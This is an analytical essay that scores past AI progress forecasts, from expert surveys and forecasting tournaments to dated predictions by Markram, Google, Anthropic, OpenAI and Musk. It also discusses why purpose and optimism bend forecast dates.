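The best source of smaller questions is a survey Katja Grace ran in 2016. In it, 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences answered questions about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning at the video game Angry Birds. For each task, they estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a well-funded laboratory could build AI to do it.

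Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the 32 had happened by February 2023. The researchers had in effect expected about nine. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that they had done fairly well.

This is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks, but guessed that nine of the 32 would happen and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers did know something about which tasks would come first, since assigning their probabilities to the tasks at random would give an average score of about 0.27. But they were too doubtful about the harder-sounding tasks. Levermore's method treats 24 of the tasks as having a 10% chance, and six of those happened.

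Some of that is due to the method. Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated probability, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10% at five and a half. Using his own rough estimates of the in-between values improves the score to about 0.20. His verdicts affect the score as much as his rounding does. He ruled that AI could not yet write a good history essay, but a few months later Alexander ruled in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that it could. Reversing that verdict would worsen the researchers' score to 0.24 and put them slightly behind the person who said 28% to everything.

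Levermore also tried shifting all the forecasts. The researchers would have scored 0.25 if they had expected everything to take 1.2 times as long, and 0.24 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. He took this as a sign that they had the overall pace about right. The test is crude, because 13 of the tasks had a 10% date exactly five years out, so even a small delay moves all of them past his cut-off at once. Still, his results don't suggest that researchers in 2016 were generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. Alexander reached the same view using the 50% dates, finding six tasks forecast too early and six too late.

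Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and the forecasts were very poor. By mid-2023 nine of the tasks had happened, all earlier than the new median forecasts and some before anyone had filled in the questionnaire. For example, a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, which Alexander's judges accepted as good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the 2022 respondents gave a date of 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That would not explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT managed three months after the survey closed, which had medians of four, five, five, nine and ten years.

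Alexander suspects that researchers in both surveys may have been expressing how hard a task seemed rather than forecasting a date, so that "hard but doable" always meant about six years away. That answer would look very accurate if given in 2016 about something that arrived in 2022, but foolish if repeated in 2022. The survey results partly support his explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six if researchers had always given the same number of years.

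Forecasts for human-level AI also drifted until ChatGPT was released, then moved much faster. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report resurveying people in 2019 who had answered the 2016 survey. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. A larger group of newly contacted researchers gave 2060 for a similar definition. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task came forward by 13 years, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI had improved in that year, but the researchers seem to have been reacting to events more than anticipating them.

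Even the record of what survey respondents used to think is a little uncertain. Alexander's table of the 2016 answers gives 2046 as the year when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller, while Zhang and colleagues give 2059. The 13-year gap seems to arise because Alexander took a simple median, while Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves.

### Tournaments and crowds

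Tournament organisers score the answers, which gives participants a reason to think carefully. They can also recruit superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about world politics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

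Both groups were badly surprised by AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

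On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four questions, but their forecasts were still poor. The four results are less independent than they look, because they all reflect large language models improving faster than people expected.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, enough to give weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule, though not over the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities,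 which suit such rules, so failing to beat them reflects less badly on the forecasters than it might seem. Still, a forecaster who claims a good short-range record should report how simple rules like these would have scored.

Extrapolating a trend can work very well when there is a clear measure to plot. According to *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook included a plot of chess programs' ratings since 1965, with the line extended to show a computer overtaking the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year. But the forecast looked only two years ahead, and AGI has no measure equivalent to a chess rating.

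Alexander reports that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did clearly better than a simple statistical rule on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, but by a smaller margin than on other subjects. Their long-range forecasts swung widely. On the easier of the site's two questions about general AI, the crowd's predicted date moved from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, then moved most of the way back. It dropped sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a larger language model that mostly confirmed a known trend. If the later dates are about right, the crowd's forecast three years earlier was off by about 25 years.

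Progress in mathematics also surprised forecasters. In late summer 2025, the institute's standing panel of experts, LEAP, forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's odds as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

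The 2027 forecast will probably still look good. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, which its rules forbid until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed this rule and put the chance at only 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030, twice the panel's figure. When the 2027 question resolves "no", his 2% will get an excellent Brier score, and a careless reader might conclude that he had foreseen slow progress in mathematics, when he had instead accounted for the waiting period.

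### Forecasts for the next twelve months

The longest public series of one-year forecasts comes from the *State of AI Report*, Benaich's annual review. By its own count, 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. In an analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, predictions about the AI industry scored 75%, and those about geopolitics or investment scored 38%.

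It is hard to say whether 48% is good. The forecasts carry no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score, and no one else answered the same questions. Many forecasts named a specific deal or threshold, and getting half of those right may take real skill. A critic could object that the forecasters chose the questions and graded their own answers. They do publish a reason for each verdict, and they were fairly strict with themselves in 2026, when they counted only two of ten forecasts as clear hits.

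A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 is easier to interpret because respondents gave numerical forecasts. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for the end of that year with the actual outcomes.

| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
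| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(The first column includes the results of OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was running. Some people answered before the organisers added them. The revenue figure was also a few months old.)

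These forecasters did much better than the researchers of 2022. They were an unusual group, since most had come through a newsletter about AI progress and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 forecast the 2025 results about equally well, which suggests that a belief in fast progress may not explain the group's accuracy.

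### Too early or too late?

The data support part of the common summary that people used to predict AI too soon and now predict it too late.

Every prediction of human-level AI that has come due has been too early, including all 15 failures in Armstrong and Sotala's database. Until AGI exists, a forecast of it can fail only in this way, and a 1970 prediction that it would take two centuries can't be scored yet. The database therefore shows that some early predictors were far too optimistic, but it doesn't show that most of them were. If AGI arrives around 2030, the 82% of voters who in 2006 said "more than fifty years" or "never" will have been far too pessimistic.

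Distant forecasts of particular abilities have the reverse problem. In 2016 the researchers' median date for matching the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, was 2051. The Chinese company DeepSeek announced in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student got 90. The median date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, forty years after the Riemann proof. These errors are very large, but by 2026 the only error anyone can detect in a forecast for 2051 is that the date was too late. One-year predictions have the opposite bias. The *State of AI Report* says its failed predictions were more often wrong about timing than direction, and a forecast that something will happen within twelve months can be wrong about timing only if it expects the event too soon.

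The fairest test is a question about a quantity on a fixed date, since the answer can turn out higher or lower than the forecast. Results on all three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament were higher than forecasters expected. Of the five benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey, two were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters forecast how long a software task AI would manage with 80% reliability by the end of the year, giving medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

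Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on exam-like tests of language, mathematics and coding, though their errors have shrunk as they adjusted. This pattern does not hold for all forecasts. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected at writing and coding but slower at robotics and games. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters believed in very fast progress, found that actual progress was slower than in its scenario. The same tournament participants who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

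### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Almost all the forecasts scored so far cover three years or less, apart from the 2016 survey, which covers about six. DeepMind's forecast covers twenty, so evidence about long forecasts in other fields would be valuable, but there isn't much. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead. He concluded that the historical record shows rather little about how well long-range forecasting works, though he did not conclude that it is impossible. Most old forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and hardly any had a baseline to show whether the questions were easy.

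Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) report a more encouraging result in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They assessed the overall accuracy of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 as quite high. These forecasts have a suitable time horizon for a comparison with DeepMind, and a roughly suitable subject. But accuracy differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies with mainly physical effects, so even this one field doesn't provide a single level of accuracy to apply to other forecasts. The comparison is also limited because better sensors and lighter armour improve on things armies already had, while no weak AGI existed in 2010 to improve on.

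The most careful evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised superforecasting, and his colleagues. Their 2023 paper, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time for border changes. This gives some hope that expertise can improve forecasts made decades ahead. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and AGI would be a very large change.

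Forecasters have no long-range scores yet, and at present their short-range accuracy gives little reason to prefer one person's AGI date to another's. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had practically no correlation with their views about disasters by 2100. The accurate forecasters were spread across the optimists and the pessimists, and believers in early and late AGI did about equally well at predicting the 2025 benchmarks. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because the participants were all rather similar in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to see, and no one yet knows which views about 2100 are correct.

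There are good reasons the skill might not carry over. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts become accurate at tasks they repeat and get prompt feedback on, like forecasting tomorrow's weather. A person who predicts AGI does it once and waits decades for the result. They also separate progress that comes from steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, which no one could sensibly date. Next year's benchmark scores depend mostly on the first kind, but anyone forecasting twenty years ahead has to allow for ideas nobody has had yet.

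The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, the same year as DeepMind's twenty-year forecast. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Müller's partner in the 2012 poll, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance. Only five AI experts answered, and they gave it 9%. Legg's two old forecasts, which use his own definition of AGI, imply a 58% and a 71% chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

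## How other organisations' dated predictions have fared

People who answer surveys and tournament questions mostly gain nothing from predicting an early or late date. But an organisation that names a date for an AI goal is usually also asking for something, such as a grant, an investment or a change in the law. DeepMind's founders were looking for money in 2010, so their twenty-year project belongs with the second kind of prediction.

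### Brains, robots and cars around 2010

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that his team could do it within ten years. Markram ran the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, whose researchers simulated pieces of rat brain cell by cell on an IBM supercomputer. He then led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose in January 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. The prospect of a simulated human brain was a large part of the project's appeal.

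In 2015 Markram's team published a simulation of a tiny piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. By then hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management, and its board had removed Markram from the leadership. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its researchers had produced detailed brain atlases and some useful software, but had not simulated a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 without having sent TED the hologram.

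More money or a few more years would probably not have been enough for Markram to keep his promise. Nobody knew enough about how human neurons connect to say what a complete simulation should contain, so success depended on discoveries that no one could schedule. The deadline also came too late to protect the funders, because the Commission had already been paying for almost six years when Markram's ten years ended in July 2019.

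Vicarious, a Californian start-up, is the closest match to DeepMind. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded it in 2010 to build software that thinks and learns like a person, and Peter Thiel's venture firm invested early in both companies. In 2013 Vicarious announced a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep machines out. It later turned to industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet bought most of the company for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in, and DeepMind took on some of its researchers, including George. Vicarious doesn't seem to have given a public date for human-level AI, so there is no forecast to score. If its founders ever told an investor it would take twenty years, few people would now have a reason to remember it.

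Google's prediction about driverless cars fared better. In September 2012, at the signing of a law that opened California's roads to driverless vehicles, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until "ordinary people can experience this", which gives a deadline of September 2017. In April 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began giving rides to volunteers from the public around Phoenix, Arizona, with an employee behind the wheel in case something went wrong. If the test is whether ordinary people could "experience" the technology, Brin's prediction came true five months before the deadline.

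Many reporters, though, took Brin to mean that anyone would be able to use a driverless car by 2017. Waymo first offered the general public rides with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in the Phoenix suburbs. On that reading, the wait was eight years instead of five. In early 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Brin's date was too early, but people who dismissed driverless cars as hype around 2018 made a larger mistake.

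### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch to investors, from whom it was seeking up to $5 billion. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. An investor who believed this could act on it only by investing immediately. The prediction can't be fully judged yet because it concerns the generations of models after 2026, but the early signs are against it. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel suggested to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading companies were still trading places every few months. Amodei replied that he thought an advantage was gradually building up.

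The company's best-known date comes from March 2025, when the White House had asked for advice on an AI plan. In its reply Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI" by four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work has
- the ability to reason through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a capable employee would
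- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

The definition is good by the standards of this field. The date is much less clear, because Anthropic and Amodei worded it differently on different occasions. The submission has a cautious version and a confident one, and Anthropic worded the date even more firmly in a summary on its website, which it attributed to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Four days after the submission, Amodei gave a wider range at a public event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

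| When | Wording | When it could be proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | Could come as early as 2026, but might take much longer | Never |
| March 2025, submission | "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never, strictly |
| March 2025, same submission | "Will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| March 2025, website | "We expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Spring 2027 |
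| 10 March 2025, Amodei | Two, three or maybe four years, with 70 or 80% confidence | March 2029 |
| Early 2026, Amodei | A 50/50 hunch of one to two years, maybe one to three | Early 2029 |

The website's version is the fairest one to score, because it states what the company expected and Anthropic chose to publish it. Critics will naturally quote it, while supporters will quote the submission. However, the website presents the essay as more confident than it is. Amodei has also recalled the essay this way. He told Patel that he had written "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", and added that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

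In early December 2026 the prediction still has a few months left. Two of the four properties look easy to satisfy, because models can already operate computers and steer robots, and Anthropic set no success rate for either. The first is harder. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which meets the requirement for mathematics, but the definition asks for most disciplines. The third is the most doubtful, since AI agents still often need a person to rescue them within a single day's work. One reader, commenting on a collection of AI predictions by jessicata (the username of the researcher Jessica Taylor), pointed out that the definition is less demanding than it sounds, because it covers what a Nobel laureate could do in hours, days or weeks, while prize-winning discoveries take years.

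Amodei told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if the "country of geniuses in a data center" existed. In early 2026 he thought it was very clear that it did not exist, and it doesn't seem to have passed that test since.

Anthropic gave the date while asking the government to tighten controls on chip exports, aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. The last request would greatly benefit a company that sells AI, and all three sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. But Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the law should require developers like itself to test for them, which would be an odd request if it only wanted money.

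### Ninety per cent of the code

At the same event on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant, or whether to count lines, finished products or something else. He was answering a question about jobs, and added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together.

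The six months ended in September 2025, and by any industry-wide measure he was wrong. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that people put to use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the gap between these estimates and the prediction is too wide for that to matter much. In the collection, jessicata also marked the prediction false, and said that the share of code merged at big technology companies would be a more sensible measure than lines of code worldwide.

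Amodei defends the prediction by saying that it came true in some places. "It happened at Anthropic," he told Patel, and with many people who use its models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already checked the claim about Anthropic in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and his understanding was that it was not true even there. Anthropic's later figures support him. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, and Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share were above 90%.

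The accounts may be compatible, because programmers use many small scripts once and never merge them, and AI probably writes nearly all of those. Individuals also passed the mark long before the company did. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months, though he is not a typical programmer.

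Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. Amodei's prediction missed, but a sceptic who expected that share to stay below a fifth for the next year or so would have been much further from the actual figure.

The prediction's measure is a worse problem than its date, because the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to what listeners wanted to know. Many people took Amodei to mean that companies would soon need a tenth as many programmers. As Redwood Research explains, AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises AI's share without adding much to what a company achieves. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Amodei conceded to Patel that the share of lines is "a very weak criterion". In early 2026, he estimated that coding models sped up the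 work by 15 to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

### OpenAI grades its research intern

OpenAI's dates are targets. On 28 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by 2028. He also wrote on social media that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet these targets. Bellan (2025) reported in TechCrunch, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, that OpenAI had finished becoming a public benefit corporation the same day. That change made it easier for the company to raise money.

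On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal, a research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this last figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. The figure also counts the time agents spend on tasks they fail.

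The success rates are more informative. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the October figures from a follow-up that OpenAI published in November.

| Length of task for a person | Agents finished it without help in March | In October |
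|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large, although OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The rates also range by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Still, a month after OpenAI declared that it had an intern for tasks lasting days, its agents failed or needed help with about two thirds of the tasks that take half a day to a day.

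None of this contradicts OpenAI's definition. Interns work under direction, so a system that needs help can still qualify. The definition also requires only that the system "can" do such tasks, so it could cover one that succeeds nine times in ten or one time in ten. Naming a success rate in October 2025 would have made the target a real test, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have done so.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, decided what would count as reaching it, measured its own progress and then announced the result. Each of these roles gives an organisation some freedom to make choices that favour itself. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Both choices are defensible, but an outsider can't tell how much they affected the result. The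 company didn't have to publish a result at all. If September had gone badly, it could have said nothing, and most people would have forgotten the goal by the end of the year.

The least flattering figures come from OpenAI's own announcements, which counts in its favour. It called its measurements preliminary, and it wants the law to make AI companies publish their progress in automating research. Self-grading can be strict, as the *State of AI Report*'s was in 2026. A company also has a reason not to exaggerate, because claiming to have automated its own research invites scrutiny from regulators.

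Outsiders can't easily do the grading instead, though. METR (2026) tried to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they produce. One version of the calculation, which allows AI to help more with unimportant code than with important code, gave a factor of 2.33 to 2.66. METR said this could be too high if AI uses more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, or if researchers are generating barely useful code, perhaps because it is fun. Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle these questions, but METR didn't have it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. They tested public models, whereas OpenAI's goals concern what happens inside the company.

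There is still time to define success more clearly for the second goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Bellan described it in 2025 as fully automated, but in September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that works "under human supervision", which sounds easier to achieve. An outside group could specify now how long the projects must be, how often the system must succeed, and how much help it may have, and then choose the test projects itself.

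### How a purpose bends a date

People can honestly predict dates that are too early, because they tend to expect their own projects to go roughly to plan even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. In a well-known experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took 55. So even a forecaster who allows extra time for things going wrong may not allow enough.

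Having a stake in the outcome makes this worse. In a later study, Buehler and his colleagues asked Canadians when they would file their tax returns. Those who expected a refund predicted that they would file much earlier than the others did, but they filed only a little earlier. Wanting the money was enough to make their predictions more optimistic, even though they weren't trying to impress anybody.

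Company founders seem especially prone to optimism. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed nearly 3,000 people who had recently started or bought a business. About four in five put their own chances of success at seven out of ten or better, but only 39% rated a similar business's chances that highly. A third put their own chances at ten out of ten. Gavin Cassar (2010) found that people who had drawn up financial projections for a new venture were more over-optimistic than those who hadn't, perhaps because making projections leads people to imagine how things will go right.

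Investors then add a bias of their own, even if every founder is honest. Suppose five equally good teams estimate when they will have a working machine, and their estimates scatter around the true date with a standard deviation of five years. On average, the earliest estimate will be nearly six years too early. If investors back the team with the earliest date, predictions for funded projects will be too optimistic on average, even though the full set of estimates was unbiased.

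Some people shade their forecasts on purpose. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. The forecasts had not improved in seventy years. They reasoned that honest forecasters would have learnt something in that time, and concluded that promoters were understating costs to get their projects approved. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because investors' preference for optimists would also make the errors persist from one generation to the next.

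Hassabis' interview with Axios doesn't support the claim in Tech Jack Solutions' *DeepMind CEO Moves AGI Target to 2029* that he acknowledged using forecasts as "deliberate policy pressure instruments". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (May 2026) reports that he had closed a Google event by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He explained that he chose terms that were "a little bit provocative" partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. When asked about the date, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and attributed the forecast itself to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path.

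He had given Semafor another reason for the phrase a few hours after the event, saying that his team had debated it and that he wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking. Both reasons could be true, but a person who picks striking words to create urgency has the same motive to prefer 2029 to 2032 when both seem plausible, and the example of the taxpayers waiting for their refunds suggests that he could do so without noticing.

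### What insiders know

A defender of the companies could reply that their leaders also know things that nobody else does. They try out models months before the public, and they know how much computing power they have ordered for the next ones. Some of their predictions have been very good. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei what to expect three years later, and Amodei described systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person over an hour of conversation. In 2026 Patel told him he had been right. (Patel was nevertheless unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system would be able to do a large part of white-collar work.)

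Companies can also be too cautious in public, since a bold date invites ridicule if it fails and attention from regulators if people believe it. jessicata's collection of predictions includes one from late 2025, in which OpenAI said AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a significant discovery, so OpenAI's date was at least a year too late. The prediction was too cautious even though the announcement also contained policy recommendations, which gave OpenAI good reason to make AI sound imminent.

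Forecasters with less commercial interest have made the same mistake. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published forecasts of AI progress for the year. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that by the following month her predictions about software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

By contrast, eight of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded expected too much of AI. This is partly a selection effect, as jessicata acknowledges, because people who expect little to happen seldom announce it. In one of the eight, xAI's Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. During 2025 he predicted superintelligence that year, or "next year for sure". Musk presumably sees as much of the inside of an AI company as anybody does, yet his predicted date has kept moving later.

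Inside knowledge probably helps a forecaster most over a few months and very little over ten years, because nobody has yet seen the models of 2036. Amodei's prediction about code is therefore awkward for anyone defending insiders' forecasts. It concerned his own industry and covered only six months, yet he seems to have been wrong even about his own company.

A company's spending on computing power might show how firmly its leaders believe their dates, since buying it years in advance is expensive, but Anthropic's spending fits both a sincere belief in 2027 and a private expectation of 2030. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying less computing power than some competitors if it expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year.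 If he bought enough computing power for that to continue through 2027, and growth came a year late or was only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt. He would have this good reason for restraint whichever date he believed.

### From the plan to the record

Kahneman used to tell a story about a textbook he helped write in Israel in the 1970s. He asked his co-authors how long the job would take, and they all guessed about two years. Then he asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how long similar teams had needed. The expert, who had just guessed two years himself, said about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

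Flyvbjerg turned this lesson into a method he calls reference-class forecasting. The planner finds similar completed projects, measures how far each overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match, without making exceptions for what seems special about the new project. British transport officials adopted the method in 2004. Under their original guidance, the promoter of a railway had to add 40% to the estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance.

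Doing the same for AI dates is much harder. Flyvbjerg had hundreds of finished projects, whereas the table below has only eight predictions that have come due. They aren't a random sample, because people remember them for being famous or embarrassing. Some also overlap, since the two brain projects shared a leader and an idea, and Amodei's two predictions about code were likely to both come true or both fail. Only the two from OpenAI clearly came true, and OpenAI graded one of those itself.

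The table suggests a rough correction for achievable goals. Fully driverless rides took 1.6 times as long as Brin's five years. If Claude's share of Anthropic's code was still under 90% in May 2026, reaching 90% had already taken more than 2.3 times Amodei's six months. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. Multiplying his forecast by 1.6 gives roughly the start of 2030 to the middle of 2031, and multiplying it by 2.3 gives the middle of 2031 to the second half of 2033. Two cases are weak evidence for this correction, and it doesn't account for the possibility that AGI will turn out like the simulated brain, which was predicted to take ten years and still hasn't been achieved.

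| Who and when | Prediction | What it was for | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, July 2009 | A human brain within ten years | Public support for the research | July 2019 | Missed, with no end in sight |
| Human Brain Project, 2013 | A simulated human brain from a ten-year programme | European research money | 2023 | Missed |
| Vicarious, 2010 | Software that learns like a person; no known date | Start-up investment | None | Alphabet bought most of it in 2022 |
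| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars within five years | Support for a new law | September 2017 | Met with a safety driver; three years late without one |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Makers of the best 2025–26 models will be uncatchable | Up to $5 billion of investment | After 2026 | Open, but doubtful |
| Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | Public statement by a company head | End of 2025 | Missed |
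| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Advice to the US government | Spring 2027 | Open, and probably not yet met |
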